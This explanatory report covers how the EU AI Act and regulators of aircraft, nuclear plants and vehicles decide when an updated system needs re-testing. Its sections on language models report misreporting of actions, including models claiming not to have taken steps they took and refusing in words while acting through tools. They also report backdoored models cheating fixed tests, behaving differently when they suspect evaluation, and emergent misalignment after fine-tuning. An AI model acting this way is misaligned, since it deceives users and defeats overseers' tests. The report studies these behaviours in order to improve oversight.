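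An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the tool fails on 15% of applications from a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and on 2% of the others, deVadoss calculates that a 400-case audit would approve it 85% of the time. Giving that group its own guarantee would take about 31,200 randomly chosen cases, or only 312 if the vendor knows which applicants belong to the group and the auditor samples from them directly.

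### What the AI Act requires after release

The AI Act already has two duties of the kind both groups favour. The European Commission's *Article 72*, the official text as amended, requires a provider to collect and analyse data on its high-risk system throughout the system's life and check that it still complies. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan proportionate to the technology and the risks. The hiring company would have to get much of its data from customers such as the supermarket, because only they see which applicants they interview and hire.

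The other duty is to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

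Unlawful discrimination can be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), an infringement can be widespread if one operator harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. A hiring tool that marks down older applicants in France, Spain and Italy could therefore fall under the two-day limit. The guidance also confirms that providers have no duty to report incidents that are not serious, so an authority may not learn of a near miss.

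After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 73 does not require a new conformity assessment, though a correction may be a substantial modification that requires one. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A vendor that retrains every week will find it easier to comply if it has kept each version, since a fingerprint can identify the version that caused the harm but cannot be used to recreate that version.

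### How the 2026 amendment changed these duties

The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. Two vendors of similar hiring tools may therefore measure different things, which would make the tools hard for an authority to compare. The guidance is due only three months before the rules for hiring tools begin.

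The amendment also changed who receives some of the reports. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The same applies to high-risk AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This should make it easier to notice when one model causes similar problems in several countries.

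Neither duty has any practical effect yet for high-risk systems because, as the Commission explained to the Council in December 2025, no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. Older systems that are exempt from assessment will also be exempt from monitoring and incident reporting. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment, reports that the Commission had still not published its final guidance on incidents, which was due in August 2025. Only a few member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact.

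The separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models do apply, and an early case tested them when OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) finds that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Incident reporting can therefore start an inquiry within months, but regulators still depend heavily on what companies notice and disclose.

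### The case for fewer duties before release

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in his book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. He thinks society can deal with most problems later, through the courts and existing law, and should restrict a technology in advance only if there is a compelling case that it will do serious harm. On this view, requiring assessment adds a definite cost to every product to prevent a harm that most of them would never cause.

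The economist Steven Shavell set out much of the theory in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. A company usually knows more than a regulator about the risks of its product and the cost of reducing them. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions no regulator has thought of. Liability also costs little to administer when no harm occurs, because courts deal only with the cases people bring.

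Europe's experience gives this group some support. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards and authorities were not ready, so vendors could not be sure what a good assessment would contain. Courts can apply a general duty of care to a new product without waiting for a finished standard.

Shavell thought a complete solution would use both liability and regulation. He argued that liability works badly when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause or is likely to escape a lawsuit. Hiring tools and frontier models each raise one of these problems.

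### Harm before detection

Monitoring cannot raise an alarm until something has gone wrong, usually several times. In one set of simulations, deVadoss raised a system's failure rate after its first 1,000 cases and tested whether a statistical monitor detected the change within the next 1,000. When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor detected the change in every run, after an average of 55 cases. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor detected the change in 45% of runs, after an average of 490 cases.

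An employer can undo some of the harm from a faulty hiring tool by rereading the rejected CVs. Correcting errors after release doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment, and it fails completely if one incident could kill thousands of people. A company can reduce the harm by releasing an update to a few users first, but those users still take the risk.

Unlike a recruiter, the simulated monitor also received immediate feedback on whether each decision was right. A supermarket can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, so it cannot directly count the good candidates its tool turned away. It can compare shortlisting rates between groups, which will reveal some kinds of discrimination but not whether the tool is bad at judging everyone.

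Incident counts can mislead in the other direction. If a tool fails on 8% of applications and a recruiter fails on 1%, replacing the tool with the recruiter prevents seven failures in every 100 applications. By deVadoss's reasoning, this is worth doing only if paying a recruiter to handle one application costs less than 7% of what one failure costs. An authority that counts only the tool's failures will always favour switching it off, however much the recruiter costs.

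### Who can prove the harm?

A rejected applicant usually sees one decision and doesn't know how the tool treated anyone else. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, but only after the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The most useful facts would be error rates by age or sex, which a good assessment produces. Without a pre-release test, it is also harder to show that the vendor should have known about the problem.

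Supporters of liability can reply that courts may order companies to disclose evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues consider alongside the AI Act, also lets courts presume that software was defective if its maker withholds evidence it was told to disclose, or if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. These rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but they do little for the job applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or a missed job.

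An expiry date could make negligence easier to prove. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence if the rule was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. deVadoss argues that if regulation required vendors to file claims with expiry dates, running a tool past its date or ignoring an alarm would break a duty the vendor had put on record. A court would not need to work out what a reasonable company would have done. But the vendor has to test the tool before filing the claim, so this argument supports combining liability with assessment.

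The inability to pay is the harder problem for frontier models. No developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions, and a large enough disaster might leave no working court to order compensation. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, and developers would have to carry insurance. Developers would then have a reason to act before a catastrophe, if a smaller accident comes first and someone can sue over it.

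One compromise for hiring tools would be to drop the formal assessment but require vendors to keep every version, its test results and its logs for use in court. Vendors would still have to do most of the work, because the EU's assessment of a hiring tool consists of the vendor checking its own records, and producing those records takes more work than checking them.

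## Do test results still hold after an update or after release?

The European rule lets the vendor of a hiring tool decide whether an update is substantial, which is safe only if changes that look small have small effects.

Researchers have studied this mostly in language models and clinical software. They have found that many changes barely affect test results, but a few that look trivial affect them a lot.

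### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on their own examples to make it better at one job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. They wrote 330 requests that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

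After one training pass through a dataset called Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% (about 18 of 330 answers) to 31.8% (about 105). Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on a second dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 23.9% and Llama's to 12.1%. Refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca training lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, still more than three times its original rate.

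Both models are now old, but *SafeTune* (2026) reports that later studies found the same effect across several families of open-weight models.

Refusing malware requests matters little for a tool that only returns a ranked list, so these figures are more relevant to a public chatbot than to the hiring tool. For both, though, a description of the training data does not reveal everything the training changed. A vendor that fine-tunes its tool on CVs can truthfully say that the update improves how the tool reads CVs, but the update may also have changed something else.

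### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

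The two training sets were nearly identical, so no rule based on how much the data had changed could have told them apart. A vendor that tested only code quality would also have missed the problem.

The effect varies in strength. Nadaf repeated the training on one open model with 14 billion parameters and collected 400 answers from each version. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Versions trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the security-course data did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the harmless framing no longer helped. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts where it will appear. Developers might eventually use such predictions to choose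 what to test, but the predictions are too rough to replace testing.

### The same model with different tools and prompts

A vendor can change a product a great deal without touching its model. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured this by holding four open-weight models fixed and varying only the harness, the software that decides what a model sees, which tools it can use and who checks its actions. Each model served customers of a simulated bank in 156 cases, under rules that paraphrase EU law. There were five harnesses:

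- A pipeline looked everything up in advance and asked the model for one decision.
- A tool loop let the model work step by step with the bank's full manual in view.
- A search version made it look up the manual's rules for itself.
- A memory version added years of harmless customer history.
- A reviewer version had a second copy of the model approve each action.

A case counted as correct if the model neither broke a rule nor failed to do something it should have done.

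| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% (search) | 93.6% (reviewer) | 11.5 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 84.6% (tool loop) | 92.9% (reviewer) | 8.3 |
| gemma-4-31b | 89.7% (search) | 93.6% (pipeline) | 3.8 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 87.8% (search or memory) | 89.7% (reviewer) | 1.9 |

The Qwen model followed the rules more than the other three models when there was a reviewer, but less than the others when it had to search for the rules. Huyut found no detectable effect for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The test of whether harnesses affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern is suggestive. Some changes were clear improvements. The reviewer, for example, cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the models refuse more legitimate requests.

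Huyut's first pilot would have missed all of this because it used a shorter manual and simpler cases, on which every harness scored between 97.3% and 100%. A vendor that re-tests each update with questions every version can answer could wrongly conclude that its updates are harmless.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest study to find that changing the harness has small average effects. It covers 60,112 evaluations of six leading models on tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Two of three harnesses changed the average score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options. The averages also conceal large differences between models. On the sycophancy test,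 the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A vendor therefore can't rely on a study of someone else's model to show that its own change is minor.

The wording of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, can matter more than the software. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in simulated workplaces, including a personnel department. Changing the prompt's wording moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. *History Anchors* (2026) found that four leading models chose no unsafe actions until a single sentence was added, after which they chose them more than 90% of the time. Both studies set out to provoke bad behaviour, the first by trying to trick the models and the second by using scenarios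 that already contained harmful steps. Ordinary prompt edits will usually do far less, but the harmful sentence would look as minor in a change log as a harmless one.

These studies also suggest that a re-test should check what a model does with its tools as well as what it says. Cartagena and Teixeira recorded models that refused a request in words while carrying it out with their tools. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's simulated bank, the model told the customer it had not taken a step that it had just taken. An assessor who reads only the conversation would mark those cases as correct refusals.

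A new harness can also reveal abilities that a frontier model's first assessment missed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects coding results in which the same model scored 34 to 48 points higher with one harness than with another. This supports counting new tools as a possible reason for a new assessment, as the EU code does.

### Memory that builds up in use

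An agent that remembers earlier tasks changes a little every day, even if nobody releases an update. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues measured the effect on AI office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026). They saved copies of an assistant's memory as it grew, ran the same 40 requests with each copy, and compared the answers with those of the same model without memory. They counted a violation only if the model without memory had answered safely. In one kind of failure, an assistant included one patient's details in a reply to another patient.

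Violations rose to between 30% and 50% of requests as the history grew in memory designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in a design that kept only recent exchanges. The team stress-tested the designs with requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday rates. Violations also rose with randomly chosen requests, but were less frequent.

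In another test, an assistant ran on a real Enron mailbox from the months before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated over time, but this also happened with a version without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive. An authority that sees incidents rise would need a similar comparison before blaming the system.

Irrelevant memories can also distort an agent's decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with notes about the user's private habits, such as skimming novels. The models changed 38% to 83% of critical settings to worse values, such as a quick check instead of a thorough one, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. The team had refined its scenarios to maximize this effect.

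In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents became safer after doing routine tasks. One small Llama model went from behaving safely in 14.8% of tests to 87.4% after 20 such tasks, while a Qwen model barely changed. In Huyut's bank, a long customer history raised the violation rate only from 9.6% to 11.1%.

Accumulated memory can make results better or worse depending on the model and the memory design, so a vendor cannot assume that a test with an empty memory is the best or the worst case. It could run its first assessment with a simulated year of memory already loaded. This is not enough for agents that also rewrite their own tools or retrain themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that such agents can become less safe even when the data they generate contains nothing explicitly harmful. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large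 Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that if a system can alter the procedure that checks its updates, earlier checks may no longer be valid.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed its checks and still went wrong, and the case is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

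The company had tested the update in four ways:

1. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good.
2. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
3. Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that a malicious user could cause, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
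4. A small share of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good quantitative results and released the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

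OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance.

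OpenAI did assess the update, but its tests left out the behaviour that changed, so a lower threshold for re-assessment would not have prevented the problem. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), by a former lead of the company's dangerous-capability testing, makes the same criticism. The case is better evidence for testing combined changes together, taking testers' doubts seriously, and keeping the old version ready. It also supports monitoring after release, though a hiring tool would not have millions of users to notice within two days that its answers had become odd.

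Anthropic took much longer to trace a similar problem in 2026. Users complained about Claude Code, its programming tool, for six weeks (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). Three changes to the tool had made its work worse, although the underlying model stayed the same. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another told the model to be briefer. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests of the lower reasoning setting had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic said that neither its own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the faults. The harm was poor code and wasted time, but a faulty hiring tool could produce equally scattered complaints.

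### Clinical AI in new hospitals and over time

Test results can also stop holding when nobody has changed the system. A well-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study scored how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Part of the gap may be because the study did not define sepsis exactly as Epic had. At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

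Test results can stop holding over time, just as they can when a model is used in a new place. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the mix of patients changed so much that the Michigan hospital switched off the model's alerts. In a second study by the same group, covering 24 hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

Failures this large are a minority. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. Performance fell at least slightly for 81% of them, but only 24% lost 0.10 or more on the same kind of scale. About half lost less than 0.05 or nothing. Kore and colleagues (2024) compared chest X-rays from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and found that a model's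 overall accuracy can hold steady while the images it receives change measurably. An alarm that reacts to every shift in the data would therefore send many sound systems back for assessment.

The re-assessment rule does not cover these failures. A buyer can catch some of them by testing the product on its own past cases before putting it into use. The supermarket, for example, could test it on old applications whose outcomes it knows. To catch the rest, the provider needs to monitor the product or have a deadline for testing it again.

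### Models that recognise a test

A test result is useful only if the system behaves the same way in use. Language models sometimes write in their answers or reasoning that they are probably being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that these models attacked less often and wrote more often that they were being tested. The attack rates alone don't show whether the newer models are safer or behaved better because they suspected a test.

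There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation, and its experiments indicated that this awareness was part of the cause. But suspicion does not fully explain how models behave. When the UK institute told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

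A model may remark that it is being tested without hiding anything, and it can make the same remark to a real customer. It may also notice a test without mentioning it. These remarks matter most for tests of whether a model will misbehave, and have little bearing on simple measures of skill, such as whether a tool reads dates on CVs correctly.

An update can change how readily a model recognises a test, which complicates re-assessment. If the new version scores better, the gain may partly reflect a change in how often the model suspects it is being tested. The developer can reduce this problem by reporting how often each version mentioned being tested, and by including real cases that the model has no reason to doubt.

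### What cheap tests can catch

If developers must test before they know whether a change is important, the cost of a first test matters. The cheapest kind shows only that a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ask a model for a single word or word fragment and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers each time. Their method can detect one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. If its supplier reveals those probabilities, a hiring-tool vendor could use the method to find out whether the supplier had quietly changed the language model, but not whether the change was harmful.

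A regression test runs a fixed set of cases on each version and compares the results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes doing this automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the search method or the main documents change. Such a test can take little work. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests and had a machine grade all the answers, and the rise from 18 harmful answers to 105 is far too large to be chance.

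Small test sets can also reveal problems. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 programming tasks, running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable from version to version, but tasks requiring strictly formatted output often broke. One function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The supplier may have changed the model without notice, or the difference may have been random.

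Chishti and colleagues also cite an older finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the fall came from extra formatting around the code, which a person could delete in seconds but an automated system could not. Whether an update is harmful can depend on the product that uses it, so the supplier's own tests are not enough to establish whether it is harmful for the hiring company.

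Automated grading adds a risk because an update can change how the grader interprets the answers. Gringras found that a simple keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends scoring harmless requests with the same grader, repeating the tests in every language the product serves, and having a native speaker read a sample of the answers.

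A vendor can also easily train a model to cheat on a fixed test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave when a request contained a hidden phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. Regression tests are useful to honest vendors checking for accidental changes, but an authority that suspects cheating needs different methods.

### Where to set the threshold

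Vendors of systems built on language models cannot safely rely on the description of a change alone to decide whether re-assessment is needed. Fine-tuning on harmless data, a new way of looking up documents and a one-sentence edit can each affect test results more than a major release. But the null results show that a full assessment after every change would usually find no difference.

Two thresholds would fit this evidence better than one. Any change to the model, prompts, tools, document search or memory design would trigger a short regression test that includes cases unrelated to the purpose of the change. A full re-assessment would follow if that test showed a real decline, or if the system gained a new purpose or the power to take new kinds of action. The AI Act does not explicitly require the regression test, but a predetermined change plan could include it.

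The vendor would have to allow for false alarms. If it runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing by luck when nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. The vendor should therefore first repeat a failed check with more cases.

Regression tests cannot find a problem that nobody thought to test for, as happened with GPT-4o. A vendor that runs them only after changing its system will also not notice a shift in its applicants. The system therefore needs monitoring after release and a full assessment at fixed intervals, even if every update has passed its tests.

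## How aviation, nuclear power, vehicles and other products handle changes

Long before AI vendors did, regulators of aircraft, reactors, cars and medical devices had to decide which changes require re-assessment. Their experience helps show whether a workable threshold exists and what it costs to apply.

### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that develops a new version of an approved design can ask the regulator to amend the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rule on such changes in 2000. Manufacturers were launching fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing approved ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. In a later notice of the same title (2013), the agency recalled that small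 changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original aircraft.

The rule's current text is in the US government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet today's safety standards, not those in force when the FAA approved the original design. The manufacturer can use older standards in three cases:

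1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
2. The FAA finds that the change does not affect the part in question.
3. Meeting today's standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The FAA automatically treats a change as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. In other cases, the FAA must consider the change together with all relevant earlier changes, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a finding of significance by splitting a redesign into steps. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

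The FAA's 2000 rule required the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) limited this to the change and the areas it affects. This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on identifying the affected areas correctly.

The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

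In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported on MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It found that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS piecemeal and had not updated key certification documents when it made the software more powerful. The panel recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react quickly to an MCAS failure, but had not tested how they would respond to the many simultaneous alarms that a faulty sensor produces.

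The third review, by the House of Representatives' transportation committee in 2020, found that Boeing had a motive for playing down the change. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The committee also criticised the FAA's oversight, including its reliance on Boeing employees to carry out checks for the agency.

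The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had used the exception for impractical requirements in 2014 to persuade the FAA to let the 737 MAX keep an older standard for cockpit alerts. Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion.

A stricter definition of "significant" would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the safety analysis contained a wrong assumption about pilots and the FAA did not fully understand what it was classifying. The crashes also don't discredit derivative designs in general, since the previous generation of the 737 was a derivative too and has a good safety record. The panel's recommendation to evaluate the whole aircraft is more useful for AI, because it addresses the same gap as CERRE's hospital example, where an update to one system disrupts another. Congress told the FAA in December 2020 to re-examine how it amends certificates,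 but in August 2026 the rule still covered only the change and the areas it affects.

### Nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant makes the first decision about a change, using criteria that are much more specific than the AI Act's. The plant's safety analysis report describes its equipment, the accidents that the operator has considered and the calculations showing that the plant can withstand them. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, better known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that meets any of eight criteria:

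- Four cover a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important safety equipment, or the consequences of either.
- Two cover the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a result that nobody has evaluated.
- One covers exceeding or altering a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material.
- One covers departing from the methods of calculation behind the safety case.

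If none applies, and the change does not require new technical specifications in the licence, the operator can make the change. It must write down its reasons, keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of every evaluation at least once every 24 months. A hiring-tool vendor that decides an update is minor has no comparable duty to report its reasoning.

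The words "more than minimal" date from 1999. The older test was whether a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, which resembles the AI Act's recital about changes that "may affect" compliance. Operators applied the old criteria inconsistently, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal to revise the rule again. The NRC addressed this with the 1999 wording, which explicitly allows minimal increases in risk.

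The nuclear criterion on evaluation methods is worth copying for AI. A nuclear operator needs permission to change a method of evaluation unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. NRC staff also insisted in 1997 that an operator must analyse the plant before and after a change with the same method. If the hiring company retrains its model and moves to an easier bias test in the same month, the tool's score may rise even though the tool has become less fair. The AI Act requires providers to document their tests but has no explicit rule against changing the test along with the product.

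The rule is weaker at catching small changes that add up. Under it, the safety report counts as already including earlier changes, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as last updated. A long series of minimal increases could therefore pass, whereas the aircraft rule would consider them together.

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows what can happen when an operator misjudges a change. Southern California Edison decided under 50.59 that most of its steam generator redesign needed no licence amendment, and installed the new generators in 2010 and 2011. In January 2012 a tube carrying radioactive water leaked after less than a year in service, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had missed opportunities during an earlier inspection to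 spot shortcomings in the company's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the flaw, because the error was in the supplier's computer model of the steam flow.

The NRC now proposes to let operators use calculated risks, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change increases risk only minimally. Operators could also adopt new methods of analysis without asking each time, if the NRC had approved their programme for validating those methods. This is similar to a change plan for a medical device, except that it covers the methods of analysis rather than the product. An AI regulator could likewise approve a vendor's procedure for revising its tests, although nuclear operators have decades of data for calculating risks and the vendor does not.

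### Software updates in vehicles

Carmakers send out updates far more often than aircraft makers redesign their planes, so vehicle regulators approve the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. UN Regulation 156 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, EU Official Journal, 2021) requires a carmaker to obtain a certificate for this process. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), describes the assessment as an audit that includes interviews with staff.

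For every update, the manufacturer must then:

1. identify the vehicles that will receive it and any other systems that depend on the updated one;
2. determine whether it affects a system that needed approval, such as the steering;
3. determine whether it adds or alters a function, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle;
4. record the answers, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

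If a vehicle update changes something the authority approved, the manufacturer must report the change to the authority, which can accept it under the existing approval or ask for a new test report. A presentation for the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021) gives the example of a steering update that requires the approval to be extended.

The regulation also provides for a software identification number that changes whenever an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. A hiring tool could similarly attach a version number to every ranking, so that an authority investigating a complaint would know which version produced it. However, the carmakers' international association doubted the value of adding the software identification numbers to each UN regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

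There is little evidence yet on whether the system prevents harm. In the EU, it began to apply only in July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers update approved features after registration. In September 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party was still discussing updates to vehicles already in use. Several countries opposed automatically accepting each other's process certificates because they did not want to rely on another authority's audit.

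The United States has no type approval for cars, so manufacturers certify their own. In October 2020 Tesla released an update that let cars testing its driver-assistance software roll slowly through some stop signs. In early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars and removed the feature with another update. The fix was easy to make but came about 15 months after the release. Regulation 156 would have required Tesla to assess beforehand whether the function was new and whether the old tests still applied, though Tesla would have made the initial judgment itself.

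### Machinery, cybersecurity and older medical devices in the EU

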